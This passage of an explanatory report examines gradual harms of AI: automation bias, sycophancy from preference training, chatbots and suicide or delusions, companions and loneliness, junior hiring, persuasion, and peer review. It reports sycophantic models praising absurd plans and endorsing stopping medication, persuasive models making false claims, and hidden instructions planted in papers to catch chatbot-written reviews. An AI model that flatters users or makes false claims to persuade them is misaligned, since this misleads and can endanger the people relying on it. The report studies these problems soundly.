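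The evidence on critical thinking in general is weaker. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 office workers in 2025, and those who trusted AI more reported putting less critical thought into tasks they did with it. Thinking less critically may be sensible when the tool is reliable and little depends on the answer. Such a survey cannot show that anyone has become less able to think critically.

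Automation bias could grow as AI improves, because someone who finds an error in every tenth answer has a reason to keep checking but will probably stop if errors fall to one in a thousand. Airport X-ray screeners have the same problem because they rarely see real weapons, so airports project false images of weapons into the scans to test whether they notice. Hospitals and software companies could similarly add known errors to AI output to measure each month what share of mistakes their staff catch, as long as they removed the errors before anyone acted on them.

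### How training on approval produces flattery

Users find it even harder to notice an error that pleases them. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, arises largely from how companies train language models. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the company then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people slightly prefer agreement, the reward model will learn that preference along with better ones.

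Training can greatly magnify a slight preference. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over an equally good but franker one with probability *p*. In the usual model of such choices, the flattering answer's score is higher by

*d* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

In the standard idealised account, training then multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by exp(*d*/*β*), where *β* sets how strongly the procedure holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If *p* is 55%, *d* is about 0.2. With *β* at 0.1, a common value, a model that gave the two answers equally often before training will give the flattering one about 88% of the time afterwards. Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the example shows how a model can become far more flattering than anyone asked for.

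In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analysed a large set of human comparisons of AI answers and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about half a billion people used each week. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising absurd business plans and supporting a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release. It later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

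Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which looked good, and tried it with a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. User approval counted in favour of the release, although it had also caused the fault.

People noticed the change within a few days because it was sudden and they could compare the answers with those of the week before. If sycophancy had increased a little with every update for two years, users would have had no such contrast. Developers can test for sycophancy by asking the same question several times with different opinions attached and checking whether the answer changes to match the opinion. After the episode, OpenAI said it would add such evaluations to its release process.

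Flattery from AI also appears to affect judgement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, so a company that follows its users' ratings has little reason to correct the fault. However, more than a third of the American AI companion users surveyed by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) said that their bot agreed with them too much.

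### Suicide, delusions and what companies have counted

A chatbot's agreement is most dangerous when the user is suicidal or delusional. The best-known cases became public through lawsuits. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. Dupré's *A Staggering Proportion of Teens Say Talking to AI Is Better* describes the resulting claim that the company and Google had released a reckless product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. Conversation logs can show that a chatbot responded terribly to someone in danger, but not whether the person would otherwise have lived.

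Psychiatrists in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness for such cases and found 38 patients whose use of chatbots might have made their condition worse, often by reinforcing delusions. The true number could be much higher, because few doctors ask about chatbots, or lower, because delusions can also get worse without a chatbot.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported at the time, that is about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups.

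These numbers measure how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. About one American adult in 20 reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are at risk. Some may get help from a chatbot that they would not have sought from a person. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without the chatbot.

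Ordinary trials are too small to detect rare harms from chatbots. If chatbots caused one extra death a year for every 100,000 users, 10,000 people would die each year among a billion users, but a year-long trial of 1,000 users would have only about a 1% chance of including such a death. Coroners and psychiatric hospitals could reveal the effect sooner by routinely recording chatbot use, as they do alcohol use. Researchers would then need companies' data, with strict protection for users, to find out whether risk rises after heavy use begins.

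### Companions and loneliness

Emotional attachment is much more common than these crises. Among American adults who use the internet, 27% have significant emotional or social ties with AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026). OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. So many users protested, some of them grieving for a companion, that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

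The largest recent survey of young people found a link with loneliness. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. One third had used AI as a companion, and 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, as Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. After adjustment for other factors, their odds of severe loneliness were about 70% higher, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*

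A link of this kind would appear if very lonely people were more likely to try AI companions, even if AI had no effect on loneliness. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 young people are already very lonely, and that 42% of them try an AI companion, compared with 30% of the others. In all, 330 people, or 33%, will have used one. If using it doesn't change how lonely they are, 32% of users will be very lonely, compared with 22% of non-users, and users' odds of being very lonely will be about 70% higher. This example reproduces both of Gallup's figures.

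Gallup's researchers say their data cannot explain the link between loneliness and AI use. Lonely people may turn to AI, AI may crowd out friends, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may lead to both. The first explanation fits some users. The Rithm Project, a non-profit, surveyed 2,383 young Americans for a March 2026 report and found that some confided in AI because they felt unable to take their problems to other people, according to KIRO 7's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’*. Gallup's data are also limited because it did not select participants at random in 14 of the 16 countries, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026).

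Randomised trials provide stronger evidence. In trials lasting up to a week, talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely. Longer trials are less encouraging. In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers randomised only the type of chatbot and conversation, and participants decided how much to use it, so this result, like Gallup's, doesn't show that heavier use caused these outcomes.

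Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran a set of trials with 3,532 people, randomly varying how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it sought a relationship. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the more relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Using the chatbot for that month had no detectable benefit for their mental or social health. This is fairly good evidence that a chatbot's design can produce attachment without lasting benefit. The trials do not show that AI companions leave most users worse off, and nobody has run a randomised trial long enough to find out whether people who grow up with AI companions make fewer friends.

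Companies could provide such evidence before the harm becomes obvious. They already give new features to a random selection of users first, to see whether people use the product more. For a new companion feature, they could make the remaining users wait six months or a year, and ask both groups how lonely they feel and how often they see their friends.

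## Fewer entry-level jobs and a smaller share of income for workers

AI may also prevent some people from starting a career, because employers that need fewer staff can leave posts empty when people go instead of dismissing anyone. This avoids severance pay, upsets fewer people and produces no layoffs to count. American law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but they don't have to announce posts they leave empty. Graduates who have never worked usually cannot claim unemployment benefit, so they don't appear in the count of claims.

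Even a sizeable cut in hiring changes an employer's workforce slowly. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied firms that employed 823 technical workers on average and hired about 18 a month. They found that hiring fell by 7.6% after firms had a chance to buy an AI coding assistant. For an average firm in the study, that would mean about 16 fewer recruits a year, or 2% of its technical staff, a change that ordinary turnover could easily hide.

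### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States, to track employment by age and occupation. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, roughly the share of the work that a language model could do or speed up, and compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations. They also adjusted for how each firm was doing overall, so that a bad year at one company would not be mistaken for an effect of AI.

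The first version of "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", published in August 2025, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since generative AI spread. In the November version, the figure was 16%. Employment of experienced workers had remained stable.

The economists' latest update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses a simpler measure of the gap, which grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest, which produces the 19% gap (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and some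 of the young people hired there might otherwise have gone into exposed work.

The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people; increased departures contributed very little. It appears in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that the figures prove AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys.

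### Interest rates and remote work

The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Technology companies that had hired heavily while borrowing was cheap then cut back, so junior hiring might have fallen even without AI. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when the economists exclude technology firms. Brynjolfsson also points out that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, have the lowest exposure to AI (Fortune, 2026). Interest rates may explain part of the early drop, but they don't explain the gap's growth in 2026 well.

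Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause. Beginners are harder to train and supervise from a distance, and the jobs people can do at home on a computer are largely the ones AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements. When they included both remote work and AI in the same calculation, remote work still predicted a decline in early-career hiring, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also control for remote work but still find a gap. Remote work and AI affect so many of the same jobs that modest differences in data or method may determine which one appears responsible.

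Some researchers question whether beginners have fared worse than other workers. The Economist reports that two economists at Google, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI had fallen as sharply for senior workers as for beginners, and that the decline began before ChatGPT.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and matched their answers to official records. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* reports that they found no detectable effect of adopting AI on earnings or hours. This is good evidence against large early losses among people who already have jobs, but weaker evidence about beginners, because existing staff can keep their hours and pay while their employer hires fewer people.

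### The newest evidence

A November 2026 paper by Raymond and Dillon came closer to a controlled experiment. GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and reviewing code, began selling its AI coding assistant, Copilot, to large firms in January 2023. Such firms tend to buy new software at scheduled contract reviews, and the 5,414 firms in the study had set their schedules before Copilot existed. Some therefore adopted it earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Interest rates and remote work affected early and late adopters at the same time, so those factors cannot easily explain a difference between the two groups.

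A year after their review, firms were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month than firms still waiting for theirs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 14%. The reviewed firms were only 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot, so if the whole effect came from those extra adopters, Copilot cut their quarterly technical hiring by 29%. This estimate is much less certain, with an interval from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40% at the same firms, but hiring of experienced ones did not change. Hiring of accountants did not fall either, although it would have in a general hiring freeze.

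This study is the best evidence so far that AI itself has reduced junior hiring. It also suggests that AI is not the main reason technical hiring fell after 2022, since Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop to wider economic conditions. Even among firms that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7% of staff to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. The study covers only large firms, so some programmers they did not hire may have found work at smaller ones. Its data end in June 2025, before AI agents could do long programming tasks.

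Later figures have weaker controls. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites data from the jobs site Indeed showing that American advertisements for entry-level jobs fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while those for senior jobs rose by 14.7%. A general slump would probably have reduced both. However, the European Central Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still attribute most of young people's difficulties to a cooling economy and mismatched skills.

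In South Korea, employment of people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and 94% of the loss was in industries with high exposure to AI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*. The country has fewer young people each year, so some decline was likely anyway. But that does not explain why the losses were concentrated in highly exposed industries, or why those industries added 173,000 workers in their fifties.

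None of this has produced mass unemployment. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that the American unemployment rate fell to 4% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs. The rate excludes people who aren't looking for work, and 178,000 people left the workforce that month. *Class of 2026* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a left-leaning research group, also reports job growth in the occupations that young graduates often enter. AI has probably reduced junior hiring in programming, but for most other occupations the evidence is still too weak to separate its effect from other causes.

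A poor start to a career can lower earnings for years. Canadian graduates who entered the job market in a typical recession initially earned about 9% less than those who graduated in better times, and took around ten years to catch up.

### A shortage of seniors ten years later

Hiring fewer juniors can also leave a profession short of experienced people much later. A profession that hires 1,000 juniors a year, trains them for ten years and then employs them as seniors for 25 will have 25,000 seniors if nobody leaves early. The table shows what happens if employers cut junior hiring by 20%, to 800 a year.

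| Years after the cut | Seniors if hiring stays at 800 | Seniors if hiring returns to 1,000 after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 15 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| 25 | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| 35 | 20,000 | 22,000 |

For ten years the number of seniors does not change, and employers save the wages of the juniors they did not hire. After 15 years the shortage of seniors is still only 4%. Even if employers then restore hiring immediately, the shortage triples to 12% over the next decade, because the ten cohorts already in training are small. Employers could recruit more than 1,000 juniors a year to catch up, but the extra recruits would also take ten years to become seniors.

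*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about timing for jobs in which people learn to judge work by first doing it themselves. Individual employers have little reason to prevent the shortage of senior workers, since a firm that pays to train a junior worker may later lose that worker to a rival. An agreement to share training costs would help, but firms are unlikely to seek one while they still have enough senior workers.

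The shortage would not matter if AI could do the seniors' work by the time the shortage arrived. AI could improve a lot in ten years at the present rate of progress, and the cut in recruitment would then have spared young people a decade of training for jobs that were about to disappear. A smaller advance might also be enough. If AI made each senior 25% more productive and demand for their work did not grow, 20,000 seniors could do the work of 25,000. Quicker training would help less, because to make up for the lost recruits on its own, it would have to shorten the ten years to less than four.

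Employers are not yet acting as if they need fewer senior workers. The firms that adopted Copilot hired as many experienced software engineers as before, and the people they chose had about 1.3 more years of experience. But employers' plans may be changing. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. Managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced staff over the next two years, with a larger reduction for beginners. The researchers had predicted that managers would expect AI to increase their hiring of experienced staff.

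Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are a risky basis for such plans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals were still struggling to fill radiology posts. If the profession had followed his advice, it would have been short of people to do the work and to check the AI, and deskilling among the remaining doctors would have made the shortage worse.

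### Labour's share of income

Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income, the total earned from production in the country, in the third quarter of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece* puts the share's peak at about 58%, in 1970, and says that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since 1929. The decline began half a century before ChatGPT, so the latest fall is not necessarily due to AI. Economists' explanations for the decline include earlier technology, cheap imports, the growth of very large firms, weaker unions and lower taxes on capital. Part of it may be due to accounting, because more partners in law firms and hedge funds now receive income that is counted as profit in the statistics.

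AI can also lower workers' share of income without replacing anyone. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth of the employees. When spending on AI raises profits at companies like Alphabet, a larger share of the country's income goes to firms that employ few people. If workers' pay rises by 4% and total income by 6%, a labour share of 50% falls to 49.1%, even though everyone may have kept their job and got a pay rise.

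Productivity figures, which measure output per hour worked, do not isolate AI's effect either. Productivity grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That is faster than the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but slightly slower than the average of 2.2% since late 2019, a period that began three years before ChatGPT. Without AI, growth might have been lower or much the same. Investment in other equipment and shifts between industries also change output per hour. To find AI's contribution, researchers would need to compare firms that adopted it with similar firms that did not, as Raymond and Dillon did for hiring.

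### Whether new jobs will make up for lost ones

Average pay per hour equals output per hour multiplied by labour's share of income. At the present rate of productivity growth, average pay will therefore keep rising unless labour's share falls by more than about one percentage point a year. Economists disagree about whether output per hour or labour's share will change faster as AI improves.

Those who expect new jobs to offset the losses point out that automation makes products cheaper, leaving people money to spend on other things, and that new kinds of work have always appeared. About 60% of American workers in 2018 had occupations that did not exist in 1940, according to research led by the economist David Autor. Goldman Sachs analysts estimate that AI could displace 6–7% of jobs while raising productivity by 15%, but they also expect it to create new jobs (UA.News, *Labor's share of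 US output falls to record 52.8%*, 2026).

New companies might supply some of those jobs. Kim and Koning, in a study described in Financial Express' *A brutal 11% plunge*, found that entry-level staff made up 19% of the workforce at start-ups built around AI and 30% at others. Adjusting for industry and age narrowed the difference to about four percentage points. They note that if AI makes companies cheaper to start, an increase in start-ups could eventually make up for having fewer entry-level staff at each.

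In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how wages could instead fall permanently. AI first raises wages by increasing the value of tasks that only people can do. Once machines can do nearly every task, wages collapse, because no employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes models in which automation also makes later generations poorer, because it lowers the wages of the young, who do most of an economy's saving, and so reduces investment. People whose labour is worth little may lose political influence as well as income.

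The effect on workers depends mainly on whether AI can do the new jobs too. A power loom could not learn another job, such as keeping accounts, so displaced weavers and their children could find other work. If an AI system can learn a new occupation as quickly as a person can, history is a much weaker guide to what will happen to workers. People would still have work where customers insist on a human being, or where there is too little computing power to use AI, but that work might not pay well.

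The evidence on pay is mixed so far. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) estimates that pay in exposed occupations has fallen by about 3% for workers with 16 years of schooling, relative to other occupations, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have so far changed how many people they employ but not base pay. The case for lasting falls in wages depends mostly on abilities that AI doesn't yet have. Even if optimists are right that workers will eventually benefit, the gains could take a long time to arrive. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%.

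## Less reliable public knowledge

Economists can argue productively about AI and jobs because they trust the payroll records and most of one another's published work. Almost everyone depends on knowledge that other people have checked, whether it concerns medicines, elections or the climate. AI could make such knowledge less reliable by making persuasion easier, making people's writing and ideas more alike, producing more research than reviewers can check, and giving everyone a reason to doubt genuine evidence.

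### Cheap persuasion

Until recently, a campaign to change people's minds needed a person to hold each conversation. An AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once for very little money, and in each it can make more claims than the listener has time to check. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, the campaign has little reason to remove them, and listeners form opinions based partly on errors.

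*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the political experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI model, and rated their agreement again. AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than an unrelated chat did. The figure for elite debaters, including four world champions, was about 8 points, even though they had helped choose the topics and researched them in advance.

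AI's advantage came mainly from speed and volume. It answered almost instantly with about 290 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation.

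In earlier experiments with 76,977 British adults, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that instructions that make a model more persuasive can also make it less accurate. Models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, but under that instruction the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point to persuasiveness. The researchers also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so this ability will not remain confined to large companies.

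When researchers contacted participants from the 2026 political experiments again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a campaign drew 2% of a country's adults into one such conversation each, average opinion across the country would move by about a quarter of a point at first, and 0.04 points of that shift would remain some months later. Participants were also paid, and a campaign would struggle to hold most voters' attention for the 14 minutes a typical conversation lasted.

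Frequent conversations with a chatbot could influence people's opinions more than one or two would. If a company gave a popular chatbot a slight political slant, its users might hear the same argument many times. However, a sycophantic chatbot would more often confirm their opinions than change them. Experiments with one or two conversations cannot show how such effects build up.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing in experiments, but that real-world manipulation with AI is documented but not widespread. There is good evidence that fakes did not swamp public debate in 2024, although many people had expected convincing ones to disrupt that year's elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined 78 political uses of AI from that year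 and found that half had no deceptive purpose. The makers of the deceptive ones could have produced similar material cheaply without AI. Meta, the owner of Facebook, reported that AI content on politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checking partners identified around major elections. These findings are much weaker evidence about private conversations with the models of 2026, because outsiders cannot count those conversations.

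### Writing and ideas that grow more alike

Language models can make people's work more uniform even while improving each person's work. A model tends to give similar answers to similar requests, so people who ask it for ideas receive many of the same ones. Each user sees that the result is better than what they would have written alone, but the loss of variety is visible only to someone who compares the work of many users.

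In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, 293 people wrote very short stories, and some of them could ask GPT-4 for up to five ideas. Readers rated stories by writers with this option as more creative, and the least creative writers gained most, but the AI-assisted stories resembled one another more than the unaided ones did. The experiment covered a single short task, so it cannot show whether regular use of AI would make people think more alike.

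AI has certainly changed the language of science. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, examined 1.19 million papers for words that language models favour. Let *p* be the share of papers that would contain such a word without AI, which they projected from the years before ChatGPT, and let *q* be the share that do contain it. Even if AI put the word into every paper it touched, the share of papers written with its help must be at least

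(*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*)

In December 2025, *p* was 33% and *q* was 50% for the word "these" in abstracts, so AI had helped with at least 25% of abstracts. By combining many words and using full texts, the researchers estimated that 89% of papers showed signs of AI by that month. This includes papers whose authors used AI only to polish a few sentences. The estimate would be too high if scientists had started using words common in AI-generated text in their own writing.

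Before ChatGPT, scientists in countries where most people are not native English speakers used these words much less often than those in countries such as Britain and the United States. By 2025 the difference had almost disappeared. This helps researchers who previously struggled to publish in English, and researchers can still use similar words to express different ideas.

Some evidence suggests that the subjects of research are narrowing too. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but that research with AI covered an about 5% narrower range of topics. Much of this research used specialised machine-learning methods, which work best where data are plentiful, so the result may be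 weak evidence about the effects of chatbots. The difference in output may also be partly because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner.

Uniformity does the most damage where people rely on several independent opinions. Suppose each of two reviewers has a 40% chance of missing a flaw in a paper. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 16% of the time. If both copy the same answer from an AI model that also has a 40% chance of missing the flaw, that figure rises to 40%, although the editor still sees two reports. TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* reports that Giovanni Tripepi, an Italian epidemiologist, received two identical reviews of one paper, and that the editor agreed to find new reviewers. The problem would have been much harder to spot if the two reviews had contained the same error in different words.

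### More research than reviewers can check

AI has made papers much quicker to write, but in most fields it has not sped up checking them as much. Researchers also have a strong incentive to use it because universities and funders often reward the number of papers they publish. According to Aiken (2026), 58% of researchers in an international survey used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% the year before, yet only 22% of the American respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work.

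arXiv, a website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before formal review, is under strain. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, according to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026), more than twice as many as in any month before ChatGPT. Between 150 and 300 volunteers do the initial screening, so each had roughly 135 to 270 papers to screen that month. The site now limits each person to two submissions a month.

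Conferences have recruited more reviewers instead. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as a year earlier, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. This gave it more reviewers per paper than before, but a committee that grew so quickly probably includes many people with little reviewing experience.

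A rise in submissions can lower the quality of what journals publish even if most authors are honest. Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers a year, 200 of them unsound, and reviewers catch 80% of the unsound papers and accept all the others. About 5% of published papers will then be unsound. If AI adds another 1,000 papers, half of them unsound, and hurried reviewers now catch only 60%, the share rises to 18%. The field also gains 500 sound papers, so science may still be moving faster, but readers who cannot tell sound papers from unsound ones are worse off.

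Many reviewers have turned to AI to keep up. Pangram Labs, which makes software to detect AI writing, classed about 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference as fully AI-generated, according to *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026). Such detectors make mistakes, especially with human reviews that AI has polished.

Some reviewers use AI even when it is banned. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The trial covered papers whose authors allowed reviewers limited help from AI, and randomly placed a tenth of them under a complete ban. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI anyway. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the papers that would make a chatbot insert two unusual phrases into its review,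 but this caught only about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban.

The choice of rule made almost no difference to acceptance rates, which were 27.0% for papers under the ban and 26.5% for the others. This is reassuring about limited use of AI, but the trial compared two rules that many reviewers broke, so it does not show what would happen if AI wrote the reviews. Similar acceptance rates also do not show that reviewers caught the same number of errors.

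Human reviewing is also a low standard to compare AI against. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw that researchers had planted, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws of this kind. In another trial, at a 2025 conference, 27% of reviewers who received automated comments on their drafts revised them, and the reviews became more informative. AI may therefore improve reviewing if people use it to look for errors they would have missed. Conferences could test this by planting flaws in a few papers every year, with the authors' consent.

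Checking also delays research before anyone writes a paper. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments. The scientists came from online panels, so frequent users of AI may be over-represented.

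A longer list of untested ideas may be a sign of progress, but it becomes a problem if scientists publish ideas without testing them properly or choose whichever are easiest to test. The scientists in the survey reported a shift towards safer questions. The risk varies by field, because a computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, while a biologist still needs laboratory experiments to find out what a protein does.

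### Doubt about genuine evidence

People who know that fakes are common have good reason to be less sure of everything they see. Suppose viewers accept as real 90% of genuine videos and 40% of fakes. If 5% of the videos they watch are fake, 98% of the videos they accept are genuine. If half of the videos they watch are fake, only 69% of those they accept are genuine. Genuine videos therefore lose much of their value as evidence when fakes become common.

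Someone embarrassed by a real recording can say that it is fake, and the claim becomes more believable as fakes improve. The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit to dishonest people the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely said that AI had created a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at an airport near Detroit. Reporters could refute this quickly because thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it. A prisoner with only one video of a beating would find it much harder to prove that it was real.

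In a study published in 2025, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the liar's dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real political scandals, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. This denial won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had watched it on video. The researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake videos were still rare. Repeating the experiments now would show whether denials have become effective against video too.

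Warning people about falsehoods can also make them doubt true information. In a study of 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, published in 2024, Emma Hoes and colleagues found that fact-checks and media-literacy advice made participants less likely to believe false claims, but also less likely to believe true ones. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns of a "gradual erosion of information integrity" that weakens the shared reality on which democratic debate depends. That erosion could come from people doubting true information as well as from their believing fakes.

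AI can also help people find out what is true. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4, which responded with evidence to the reasons each person gave. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Making large numbers of specific claims can therefore also help correct false beliefs, provided that whoever runs the system makes sure the claims are accurate.

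### Why other harms may take longer to notice

Damage to public knowledge weakens the studies and news reports through which people would discover other harms. By contrast, if doctors lose skills or firms stop hiring beginners, researchers can still study the problem.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that some use of AI is harmful. A sound study will report harm 80% of the time if the harm is real and 5% of the time if it is not. Two sound studies that both report harm should raise the reader's estimate to about 97%. Now suppose that 30% of published studies are worthless and report harm half the time, whether or not the harm is real, and that the reader cannot tell which studies are worthless. The reader would then need four studies, all reporting harm, to raise the estimate above 95%. If studies appear at a steady rate, the reader will take about twice as long to recognise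 the harm.

The delay would be longer if all four teams had used the same AI model for their analysis and inherited the same mistake, since their results would no longer be independent. It would be shorter if AI helped researchers finish sound studies faster. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between fields.

Some evidence, such as payroll records, death registers and supervised exam results, is less exposed to these problems because it does not depend on persuasive writing or overworked reviewers. If agencies keep collecting these records in the same way every year, later researchers will be able to check the literature against them.

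## Hidden weaknesses in software, encryption and groups of AI agents

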